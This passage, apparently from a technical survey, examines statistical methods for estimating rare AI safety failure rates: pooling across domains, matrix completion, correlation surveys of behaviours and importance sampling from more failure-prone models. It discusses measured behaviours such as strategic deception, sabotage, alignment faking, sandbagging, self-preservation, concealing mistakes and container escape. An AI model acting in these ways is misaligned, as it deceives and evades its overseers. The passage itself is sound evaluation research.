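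This does not prove that the new ranking is better, because nobody knows the models' true traits. Xie and colleagues compared estimates with known true values only in the simulations, and on MMLU they used hidden answers only to choose $\lambda$. The top of the new ranking also looks odd, with 17 of the first 20 places going to one series of fine-tuned models whose scores leaderboard users had already questioned, possibly because the models had trained on the test questions. On the other hand, complete pooling implausibly moves Qwen2-72B, a much larger model than most on the list, from 17th place to 734th.

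The 4,272 models are also less varied than one would expect from so many. About 98% are community variants, mostly derived from a small set of related base models, so correlated strengths and weaknesses are unsurprising. A new model with a different design or training method might fit the general trait less well.

### Why the method would transfer a ranking and not a rate

The theorem assumes that the largest domain has at most a constant times as many items as the smallest. In MMLU, professional law has 1,534 questions and college physics has 91, a ratio of about 17. Safety categories can differ in size by factors of thousands. A constant that large would satisfy the assumption but make the bound too loose to be useful.

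Equal numbers of prompts would not be enough either, since a prompt that almost never produces a failure gives little information about which models are prone to fail. The theorem therefore assumes that $a$, $d$ and $\theta$ stay within fixed limits, which Xie and colleagues set to 4 in their software. At that limit, a model with an average trait cannot have a probability below 1.8% on any item, whereas a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to log-odds of −11.5. An evaluator could raise the limit, but the formula for the bound would not show how much information each response loses.

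A more basic limit is that the traits contain no information about how often models fail overall. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1 in every domain, whether models fail half the time or once in a million runs. The easiness $d$ captures the overall failure rate, and the discrimination $a$ captures the size of the differences between models. The penalty applies to neither parameter, so both must be estimated from each domain's own responses.

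Suppose an evaluator runs 20 models 10,000 times each on a rare category, and a model with an average trait fails once in 100,000 runs. Ignoring differences between models, the evaluator can expect two failures in the 200,000 runs. If data from other categories show precisely that a new model's trait is one standard deviation above average, the formula puts its failure rate at about $e^{a}$ times the average model's. That is 1.6 times if $a$ is 0.5 and 7.4 times if $a$ is 2, and two failures are too few to distinguish these cases. They also leave the average rate uncertain, with a 95% range from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times that rate.

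Testing 20 models gives a better estimate of the average rate than testing one, but the gain comes from observing the same category in other models, not from observing other categories.

### Filling in a table of benchmark scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use only published scores, whereas Xie and colleagues use the models' answers to individual questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Estimating the rest is a matrix completion problem, which Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, define as filling in the missing entries of a partly observed table of numbers.

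Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, works in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to log-odds, which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Predict each missing score as an overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus a correction. The correction is the sum of two products, each of a number for the model and a number for the benchmark.
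4. Convert the predictions back to the original scale.

The correction in step 3 assumes that two hidden factors explain how the models' strengths differ. The first is mostly general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates coding and work with long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. The median error was 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. The predictions work across domains, since accuracy did not change significantly when they removed all other benchmarks in the target benchmark's category. Accuracy did fall when they removed the benchmarks whose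 scores correlated most closely with the target's. An evaluator choosing source categories should therefore consider measured correlations before similarity of topic.

BenchPress's results for newly released models are less convincing than they look, because the error calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. Using only older models and ten known scores from the new one, BenchPress reached a median error of 2.57 points, down from 9.20 with one known score. But for a model with 25 scores, ten of the 25 errors would automatically be zero, and the median would be the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The same rule also lowers the reported error, though by less, in the headline result that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest to within 3.93 points. The authors also chose those five using the same table they tested them on, but neither problem affects the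 4.6-point error.

### How many factors, and whether safety needs its own

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number predicted hidden scores best. They also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors are always enough to explain all the differences among six models.

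Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and labelled one of them social and ethical judgment. BenchPress uses only two factors, partly because the two studies chose the number differently. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variation, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos stopped when more factors no longer improved predictions. Most of the scores behind BenchPress come from mathematics, coding, knowledge tests and agent tasks, so a factor that mattered only for a few safety benchmarks would hardly reduce the overall error. This test would probably reject such a factor even if it were real. BenchPress's success with two factors is therefore weak evidence that general capability is enough to predict safety scores.

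The BenchPress table includes a safety category. A benchmark listed as "Safety" is among the five that depend least on the general capability factor, although the differences between benchmarks are modest. The table also contains CyberGym, which measures an ability relevant to cyberattacks. But the 4.6-point error is a median across benchmarks of all kinds, most of which are not about safety, so it could stay low even if the predictions for safety benchmarks were poor.

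Published scores are also a selected sample. Developers choose which results to report, and popular models and benchmarks are heavily over-represented. The test can only hide published scores, so if developers tend to leave out embarrassing safety results, BenchPress could predict the published scores well and still be too optimistic about the missing ones.

### Errors in points and rates near zero

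An error of 4.6 points is small for a benchmark on which models score between 20 and 90, but an error in points is almost useless for judging predictions of rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, a prediction of 1% is off by less than one point but is 1,000 times too high. A method that predicted zero for every rare failure would have an error of almost zero points.

Relative errors have the opposite problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median relative error of about 8%, and chose medians partly because a few scores near zero produce enormous relative errors. Medians are sensible for summarising ordinary benchmarks, but they keep those near-zero scores, the cases most like rare failures, from affecting the result. For failure rates, a better measure would be the factor by which a prediction is too high or too low, which Anthropic used to judge its forecasts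 of dangerous answers.

Step 1 of BenchPress also can't use a score of zero directly, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. The software first moves such scores slightly away from zero. If a model has not failed in any run, its log-odds then depends on the size of that adjustment. The log-odds of 0.1% and 0.001% differ by 4.6, and the data give no reason to prefer either adjustment.

MMLU cannot test rates near zero because its questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Average accuracy was 17.1% even on the questions that Xie and colleagues found uninformative, which were much harder than the rest.

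### Correcting predictions with a few real tests

Every method so far can be badly wrong if the target does not follow the pattern of the sources. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses real test results to remove this bias. It uses other models' scores on the same prompts rather than scores from other domains, but an evaluator could apply the same correction to predictions from any source.

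CollabEval starts with a table of models and prompts. Older models have scores for most prompts, while a new model has scores for only a random fraction of them. Matrix completion predicts the new model's missing scores. If $S_j$ is its real score on prompt $j$ and $\hat Y_j$ the predicted one, the estimate of its average score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\text{tested}}(S_j - \hat Y_j)$$

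where $N$ is here the number of prompts and $n$ the number on which the new model has been tested. The first term is the average prediction. The second measures how far the predictions are off on the tested prompts and corrects for it. To keep the comparison fair, the method predicts each tested score without using it. If the predictions are 10 points too high everywhere, the correction takes off 10 points. If they are useless, a further adjustment reduces their weight towards zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the tested prompts.

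Fisch and colleagues tested this on five datasets, none of them a safety test, covering instruction following, MMLU, answers backed by sources, translation and software repair. They hid most of the scores, treated the average score over all prompts as the truth and repeated the sampling 10,000 times. Intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so about that often. When the tested fraction was small, they were on average more than 20% narrower than intervals from ordinary testing. Filling in the missing scores without the correction produced intervals that missed the truth too often, and on some datasets this uncorrected method had a larger squared error than ordinary testing.

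Narrowing an interval by 20% gives the same precision as the original method with about 36% fewer runs. If the same gain applied to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 1.1 million runs needed for a 30% error would fall to about 700,000. For most rare failures the gain would be far smaller, because CollabEval can remove only the variation that is predictable from the prompt.

In the earlier example, 1% of prompts give an agent a chance to hide its actions, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of those. Even perfect forecasts of each prompt's risk would be 0.1% for those prompts and zero for the rest. They would not show which of the risky runs will fail, and that accounts for nearly all of the variation in outcomes. The variance of the perfect forecasts is about 0.00000001, compared with 0.00001 for the actual outcomes. The correction would therefore reduce the variance of the estimated rate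 by about 0.1%, and the evaluator would still need about 1.1 million runs.

CollabEval's intervals also depend on a normal approximation that breaks down when none of the tested prompts produces a failure. The observed scores are then all zero and don't correlate with the predictions, so the method gives the predictions no weight. It returns an estimate of zero with an interval of zero width, however few prompts were tested.

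## Surveys of whether safety behaviours vary together across models

BenchPress can fill in missing capability scores because a model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on others. If safety failures were related in the same way, an evaluator could estimate a model's tendency towards a rare failure from its record on common ones. Several research groups have tested many models on many safety behaviours to see how strongly the results correlate. Their findings differ widely, and much of the difference seems to depend on which behaviours they chose and how they scored them.

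### Components and loadings

These surveys produce a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. Principal component analysis looks for a single score that captures as much of the table's variation as possible. The analyst first rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, and then computes a weighted sum for each model:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, z_{ik}$$

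Here $z_{ik}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on behaviour $k$, and $K$ is the number of behaviours. The analyst chooses the weights $v_k$, whose squares must add up to 1, to make the variance of $s$ across models as large as possible. The resulting score is the first component. Each later component maximises the variance in the same way but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the first component accounts for far more of the variation than any other, researchers often call it a general factor.

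A behaviour's loading is the correlation between its column and the component. Its square is the share of that behaviour's variation across models that the component accounts for. The squared loadings add up to the component's variance, $\lambda$ (its eigenvalue). Since the rescaled columns have a total variance of $K$, the component accounts for $\lambda/K$ of all the variation.

As with the traits of Xie and colleagues, rescaling removes the level, so a general factor can help only with ranking models.

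### A general factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) to long-term sabotage. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer, and answers each criticism by citing more impressive credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary behaviour).

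The first component accounts for 60.2% of the variance (22.28 out of 37), and the second accounts for 7.8%. The correlations between pairs of behaviours average 0.54, and 95.3% of them are positive. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the g factor in intelligence research, which reflects the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The 60.2% is an average over very different behaviours. The table below lists the squares of some of the loadings. Its last column shows how much the general score would reduce the typical error in predicting a model's result, compared with guessing the average for every model.

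| Behaviour | Loading | Share of variation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% | 73% |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 0.928 | 86% | 63% |
| Deceptive alignment (faking good behaviour in tests) | 0.789 | 62% | 39% |
| Power-seeking | 0.737 | 54% | 32% |
| Instruction hierarchy (whose instructions take precedence) | 0.428 | 18% | 10% |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) | 0.232 | 5% | 3% |
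| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% | under 1% |

A model's general score nearly determines its rank on strategic deception but is almost useless for predicting its rank on sandbagging and self-preservation. Even a loading of 0.737 reduces the typical prediction error by only a third.

The negative loading is too weak to show whether models with higher general scores have more or less self-preservation. With 24 models, the 95% range for the true correlation runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. Petrova and Burden interpret the loading as meaning that models with high general scores show less self-preservation, but their scoring rubric implies the opposite. In the rubric's example, a model is asked whether it would like its kill switch removed, and it gets a 5 if it clearly supports keeping the switch. A high score therefore means little self-preservation, and the negative loading means that models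 with higher general scores showed slightly more of it.

A general factor could reduce the amount of testing needed. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations might use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest. They also suggest that a model's general score might predict its results on untested behaviours, which would help developers anticipate failures before deployment. They add that exceptions such as self-preservation need separate attention.

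### Whether the score would predict an untested behaviour

The loadings do not test this prediction, because every behaviour helped to define the component used to predict it. The direct effect is small, since a behaviour's own scores contribute only about one part in 22 of its loading. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. The 37 behaviours include deception, strategic deception and deception resistance, two versions of long-horizon sabotage, and two of privacy. Deception and strategic deception correlate at 0.932, so either one is easy to predict from a set that includes the other. A failure that nobody has thought to test may have no similar behaviour on the list. A better test would exclude a behaviour and those similar to it, then predict that behaviour for models left out of the analysis. Petrova and Burden report no test of this kind.

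They acknowledge that 24 models are too few for the standard checks on a factor analysis of 37 behaviours. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the general factor. The first component's variance was 22.28, whereas in random tables of the same size it exceeded 5.34 only 5% of the time. The individual loadings are much less certain. The 95% range for sandbagging's loading runs from about −0.19 to 0.58, so the general factor could account for anything from none to about a third of the variation in sandbagging.

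These ranges assume that the 24 models are independent, but 21 of them come from just six developers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top five places, and Mistral's three models rank last, so the general factor may largely measure differences between developers. Petrova and Burden concede that the correlations may come from developers applying similar training across many objectives. Models from a company that invests heavily in safety training would then score well on many behaviours even if the behaviours had nothing else in common. In that case, the general score would be least reliable for a failure that developers had not yet trained against, such as one discovered after release.

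Ceiling effects weaken the prediction further, because nearly every model scores close to 5 on several behaviours, which leaves little variation to explain. The general factor accounts for an average of 69% of the variation in the six hardest behaviours, but only 22% in five with average scores above 4.5 (evaluation awareness, sandbagging, harmful content, corrigibility and self-preferential bias). Models almost always avoid rare failures, so these failures belong in the second group.

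Near-perfect scores can also create a false general factor. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this problem in personality questionnaires given to language models, where almost unanimous agreement with socially desirable statements can make separate traits look like one. This probably did not happen here, because the behaviours with scores closest to perfect have some of the lowest loadings.

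The use of a single judge is harder to dismiss. If the judge gives extra credit for a cautious, polite tone, models with that tone will score higher on all 37 behaviours, which alone would produce a general factor. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 transcripts and found almost no favouritism towards Claude models, but all three judges could prefer the same tone. Human raters' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, but the raters and the judge rarely agreed on which specific failings a conversation contained (F1 = 0.11). The scores may therefore separate good conversations from bad ones better than they separate one kind of failure from another.

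Average scores are also a poor guide to rare, severe failures. A model that scores 4 in one conversation out of ten and 5 in the rest averages 4.9. So does a model that scores 1 in one conversation out of 40 and 5 in the rest, but only this second model ever fails outright. With about 24 scenarios per behaviour, a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations would usually not appear. The models scored below 4 in 10% to 57% of scenarios, so the general factor mostly describes how they differ in common lapses under pressure.

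### Overlap with capability

Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, that score has a correlation of 0.72 with the general factor. Capability would therefore account for about 52% of the variation in the general factor, but with so few models the 95% range is roughly 16% to 78%.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed a capability component from ordinary benchmarks and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. Developers could therefore present a gain in capability as progress on safety. The correlation varies between benchmarks, though. Petrova and Burden note that scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour and power-seeking in text games, fall as capability rises.

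Tests of agents show a similar split. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on several agent-safety benchmarks and two measures of capability. The first component accounts for 48.7% of the variation. Capability, resistance to planted instructions, and one measure of judging risk load on it in one direction, and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, loads in the opposite direction. An evaluator who used a general score to predict AgentHarm results could therefore get the ranking backwards. But the median correlation between benchmarks is only 0.22, and the component changes when Meta's models are left out, so the study does not infer a safety factor.

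This matters for choosing source categories. Some failures happen because a model isn't competent enough to notice a problem, and these should become rarer as capability rises. Others, such as a successful cyberattack, require competence. A general score that half reflects capability could predict the first kind fairly well but mislead about the second.

### A shared mechanism for refusal

Refusals of harmful requests provide the best evidence that different failures have a common cause. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. They ran each configuration ten times on every request in every language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. They then applied factor analysis, a close relative of principal component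 analysis, to whether the responses were safe or unsafe. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required before treating safety as a single dimension.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They cite research in which a single direction in models' activations largely controlled refusal. A shared mechanism is a better reason to expect transfer than correlation alone, because it suggests why refusals of different harms vary together. Their conclusion also fits the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found a single direction that ranked harmful and harmless prompts well in many languages.

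The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, each run with up to four randomness settings, so the sample is less varied than 61 separate models would be. Two settings of the same model differ in estimated safety only about a tenth as much as two different models with similar failure rates. Some requests count towards several harms, which builds some correlation into the data. For example, a question about which drugs to sell to children counts as both child abuse and substance abuse. On XSafety, another multilingual dataset, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence for one dimension there borderline.

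Unsafe responses were more common for some harms than others, despite the one dominant factor. Averaged over all configurations, 13.5% of responses were unsafe for child abuse and 2.2% for requests for personal information. The configurations also did not agree closely about which harms were hardest. Kendall's W, which is 1 if every configuration puts the harms in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.465, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.46 between two configurations. A shared refusal mechanism can therefore help identify the safer models, but it does not show which harm a particular model is most likely to assist with, or how often.

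Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions by hiding random responses, whole languages or whole model families. They never hid a whole kind of harm, which would be the closest test of transfer to an untested category. When they hid a model family, the statistical model built on their estimated structure had a 0.834 chance of ranking a random unsafe response as riskier than a random safe one. A simple lookup of how often other models failed on the same prompt in the same language predicted the new models' failures better, at 0.863.

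A refusal mechanism also applies only to harmful requests, and an agent that conceals its own mistake during an ordinary task has not received one. All 18 harms could therefore depend on the same refusal feature and still provide no information about concealment, as with the twenty request categories in the earlier example of an encoder that misses a feature.

### Surveys that find several factors

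Results from separate benchmarks vary together less closely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation among models and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three reflects a trade-off in which models that were better at refusing harmful requests did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The number of factors is uncertain, because one method for choosing it supports three and another supports two, and two of the three factors rest on only two benchmarks each.

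*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same capability concept rank models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept do not. According to the study, this doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a safety concept may have several dimensions. A benchmark labelled with the relevant concept is therefore not necessarily a good source of data for estimating a rare category.

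*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports that models' safety weaknesses are often concentrated in particular domains, which an overall score hides. Some failures were common in nearly every model, including escaping from a software container to the computer that runs it. A model's overall score would not help predict such a failure, because both safe and unsafe models are prone to it.

The contrast with Petrova and Burden's single factor may partly come from how each group measured behaviour. Petrova and Burden used the same scale and judge for every behaviour, which tends to raise correlations, while separate benchmarks differ in format and scoring, which tends to lower them. The true correlations could lie between the two sets of results, but nobody has yet tested the same models and behaviours both ways.

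### Across models and across conversations

All these surveys ask whether a model that often fails in one way also tends to fail in another. A forecaster that reads prompts has a different job, which is to find the conversations in which one particular model is likely to fail. The two problems involve different correlations. If $A$ and $B$ record how often two behaviours occur in a conversation, and $m$ is the model, then

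$$\text{Cov}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\text{Cov}(A,B \mid m)\big] + \text{Cov}_m\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid m],\, \mathbb{E}[B \mid m]\big)$$

The first term measures how the behaviours vary together across one model's conversations, averaged over models. The second measures how their average rates vary together across models. Either term can be large when the other is zero.

If developers differed only in how much safety training they did, and more training reduced both malware help and concealment, the two failure rates would rise and fall together almost perfectly across models. But within any one model, malware help would occur on coding requests and concealment would occur when an agent had a chance to hide a mistake, so you could not predict a prompt's risk of concealment from its risk of malware help.

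*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that measures how behaviours correlate across one system's conversations. It simulated 1,500 counselling sessions with a mental health chatbot and measured how often each of 22 behaviours occurred in each session. The average absolute correlation between two behaviours was 0.087, so one behaviour typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another. The largest correlation was 0.511. In the larger of two clusters, worry and withdrawal, negative emotions and all-or-nothing thinking tended to occur together. The smaller cluster linked positive emotions to positive life changes and to reports of having done something rewarding.

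These are behaviours of simulated users, such as expressing distress or thanking the chatbot, not failures of the AI system. The result shows that behaviours within one system can be nearly unrelated, but not that AI failures are.

Noise also makes the observed correlations smaller than the true ones. Some behaviours occur in fewer than 1% of exchanges, so most sessions contain no examples of them, and the four models that labelled the conversations often disagreed. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the share of variance that is not noise, if that share is the same for both behaviours. If three quarters of the variance were noise, the average of 0.087 would correspond to a true value of about 0.35, which is still modest. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated models that differed in only one factor. The first component recovered 24% of the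 variance with one run per prompt and 73% with ten.

Correlation across models helps fill in a table of scores where each row is a model, but it is not enough for an encoder that reads one system's prompts. That encoder works only if different failures depend on the same features of the conversation. An encoder trained on transcripts from many models might instead learn to recognise the style of a model that fails often. This would predict failures well across the whole collection but would be useless for ranking the prompts given to any one model.

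Even within one system, failures can share features without being correlated. Suppose two independent features matter, with one failure more likely when both are high and another more likely when the first is high and the second is low. With equal weights, the two risks are uncorrelated, yet an encoder trained on both failures can learn both features and use them to predict a third. Despite the weak correlations, Zhu and colleagues trained one network with 39 heads to predict what users would do next, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. Choosing replies by a combination of 26 heads raised the predicted rate at which users return by 1.54 percentage points, compared with 0.78 when they used only the three heads that predict return directly. This is evidence that common signals help to steer towards a sparse outcome, but it doesn't show that sharing gives more accurate rates, because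 they did not compare the shared network with separate ones.

For rare failures, correlations between outcomes are almost useless for deciding whether to share an encoder. In the earlier example, an agent gets a chance to hide its actions on 1% of prompts and fails on 1 in 1,000 of those. Suppose a second failure occurs on the same prompts at the same rate, independently of the first. The two risks are perfectly correlated across prompts, so data on one would show which prompts risk the other. But the correlation between recorded outcomes is only about 0.001, because both failures almost never happen in the same run, even on the risky prompts. To see the connection, an evaluator would have to run individual prompts thousands of times or already know which feature makes them risky.

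## Experiments that borrow from models that fail more often

An evaluator who cannot run every prompt thousands of times may be able to learn which prompts are risky from a related model that fails more often. Developers usually have such models, because they keep versions from earlier in training and versions with less safety training. The evaluator studies the same failure in both models, so they no longer have to assume that different failures, such as malware help and concealment, are related. They must instead assume that the two models fail for the same reasons.

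### Choosing where to test

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on two simulated agents, a driver that fails if its car hits a wall and a humanoid that fails if it falls over. Each run starts from a random condition $x$, which is the shape of the track or the pose of the body. After fewer than 300,000 runs of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. A test with as many runs as the training would still have had about a 7% chance of finding no failure.

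The same agents had failed much more often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues kept the starting conditions and outcomes from those earlier runs and used them to train a network to predict $f(x, \theta)$, the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The variable $\theta$ describes the version of the agent, mainly by how far its training had progressed. They call this the continuation approach. They then used the predictor to choose starting conditions for testing the final agent.

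To find a single failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions (10,000 for the humanoid), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because risky conditions are much more common in these tests than in ordinary use.

### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, $Q(x)$ the probability that the evaluator tests it, and $f_*(x)$ the true chance that it ends in failure. The rate to estimate is

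$$\mu = \sum_x P(x)\,f_*(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f_*(x)$$

The second sum is an average over tests drawn from $Q$ in which each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. With $n$ tests, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator tests an input 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure on it counts for one hundredth.

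The estimate is right on average, however bad the predictor behind $Q$, as long as $Q(x)$ is above zero for every input that can occur and fail. If $Q(x)$ were zero for such an input, the test would never include it, and the estimate would be too low on average.

The predictor's quality affects the variance, which is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f_*(x)}{Q(x)} - \mu^2\right]$$

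An input adds a lot to this sum if it often causes failure but the evaluator rarely tests it. The variance is smallest when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. The square root appears because each test's outcome is partly random, and when failures are rare, the standard deviation of one outcome is about the square root of the failure probability. In practice, Uesato and colleagues drew ordinary starting conditions and ran each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$.

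In the earlier example, failures happen only on the 1% of prompts that let an agent hide its actions. With a perfect predictor, evaluators could test only those prompts, and about 11,000 runs would then be as informative as 1.1 million ordinary ones.

A poor predictor can make nearly every evaluation underestimate the failure rate, even when the average over many evaluations is exactly right, and this harm is easy to overlook. Suppose two kinds of risky prompt each make up 1% of all prompts and each cause a failure 1 time in 1,000, so the overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000. The predictor detects only the first kind, and just one test in 10,000 uses the second. In 11,000 tests, the evaluator sees about 11 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second, so the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. In roughly one evaluation in 900, a failure of the second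 kind appears. It gets a weight of 100, because the second kind is 100 times rarer in the tests than among all prompts, and the estimate jumps to about 450 times the true rate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples their estimator would often underestimate the failure rate.

### Why the pattern transfers and the level does not

To explain why old versions of an agent are useful, Uesato and colleagues consider the case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

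$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

The factor $g(x)$ describes how risky each input is compared with the others, and $h(\theta)$ describes how failure-prone each version is overall. (This $h$ is a single number for each version, not the shared encoder of earlier sections.) The logarithm of $f$ is $\ln g(x) + \ln h(\theta)$, the same form as a set of heads with shared weights and separate constants.

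If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many failures to learn $g$ from. The final version's $h$ is still hard to learn because its failures are rare, but importance sampling doesn't need $h$. If the predictor overestimates every risk by a factor of 50, the relative chances of testing different inputs stay the same, and so do the weights. The method therefore uses the earlier versions to rank inputs and estimates the level of risk from the final agent's own failures.

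Even between versions of the same agent, it would have been hard to use one version's failure rate to estimate another's. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training and found that the failure rate did not fall steadily, so the last version was not a safe choice. With ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 versions never failed and could not be ranked against each other. Guided testing led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

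The exact factorisation does not hold in practice, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, so the approach depends on how closely real agents follow it. Their results suggest that these two agents followed it fairly well. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the true rate within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| Task | Ordinary runs to find a failure | Guided runs to find a failure | Saving | Ordinary runs to estimate the rate | Guided runs to estimate the rate | Saving |
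|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

They estimated the true rates from 5 million ordinary runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, with uncertainties of about 5% and 20% respectively.

The predictor reduces the testing needed to estimate the failure rate much less than the testing needed to find a failure. One dangerous region of starting conditions is enough to find a failure, but a good estimate needs tests in every region that contributes much to the rate. The smaller reduction is still better evidence for transfer, because if the predictor had badly underestimated the risk of some of the final agent's failures, those failures would have had huge weights and the estimates would have varied wildly.

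A simpler method, which reran the agent on the exact starting conditions that had caused failures during training, did much worse. On the humanoid, it took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions. The general pattern of risk carried over to the final agent better than the individual failures did. However, the pattern may be much harder to learn for prompts than for the driving task, where 12 numbers are enough to describe a track.

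### Reweighting the outputs of a language model

Uesato and colleagues always ran the final agent and used earlier versions only to help choose its inputs. Most recent work on language models fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the output. The evaluator samples outputs from a related model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference between the models. This correction is possible because a language model assigns an exact probability to every output. If the original model generates output $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the related model generates it with probability $q(y)$, a failure is weighted by $p(y)/q(y)$. The evaluator needs both models' probabilities, which developers have but outside testers often lack.

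*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to 313 harmful requests and five open models. Its estimates agree with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the comparison is weak at that rate because 10,000 ordinary outputs contain only one failure on average, too few to measure the rate with any precision. The paper also finds that rewording a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use.

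The paper's method can mix the original model's predictions into the related model's at each token (a word or part of a word), so that no failure has zero probability. But if the original contributes 10% at each token, a single token can multiply the weight by up to 10, and 50 tokens could in theory multiply it by up to $10^{50}$. A failure can therefore satisfy the condition for an unbiased estimate and still be so unlikely under the related model that no sample of practical size contains it.

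Yang and colleagues split the variance into parts that show what makes a related model useful. With $N$ outputs, the squared relative standard error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $r$ is the share of the related model's outputs that fail. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how different its mix of failures is from the original's, and is zero if the two mixes are the same. Suppose that the related model fails 10% of the time. With $\chi^2$ at zero, 100 outputs give a relative error of 30%, even if the original fails only once in 100,000 runs. With $\chi^2$ at 100, the same precision takes about 11,200 outputs. Making the failure more common is therefore only half the task, since the related model must also fail in the same ways and in similar proportions.

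Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the related model with a score that stands in for the failure and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It doesn't need examples of the failure, which would be hard to get for a very rare one, but the score must cover every important form of the failure. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look stable while the sample misses whole groups of failures, because the outputs that would reveal the problem never appear in it.

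They tested the method on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. In others, three tokens had to appear or a profanity score had to exceed a cut-off. The rarest events had probabilities of about 1 in a billion.

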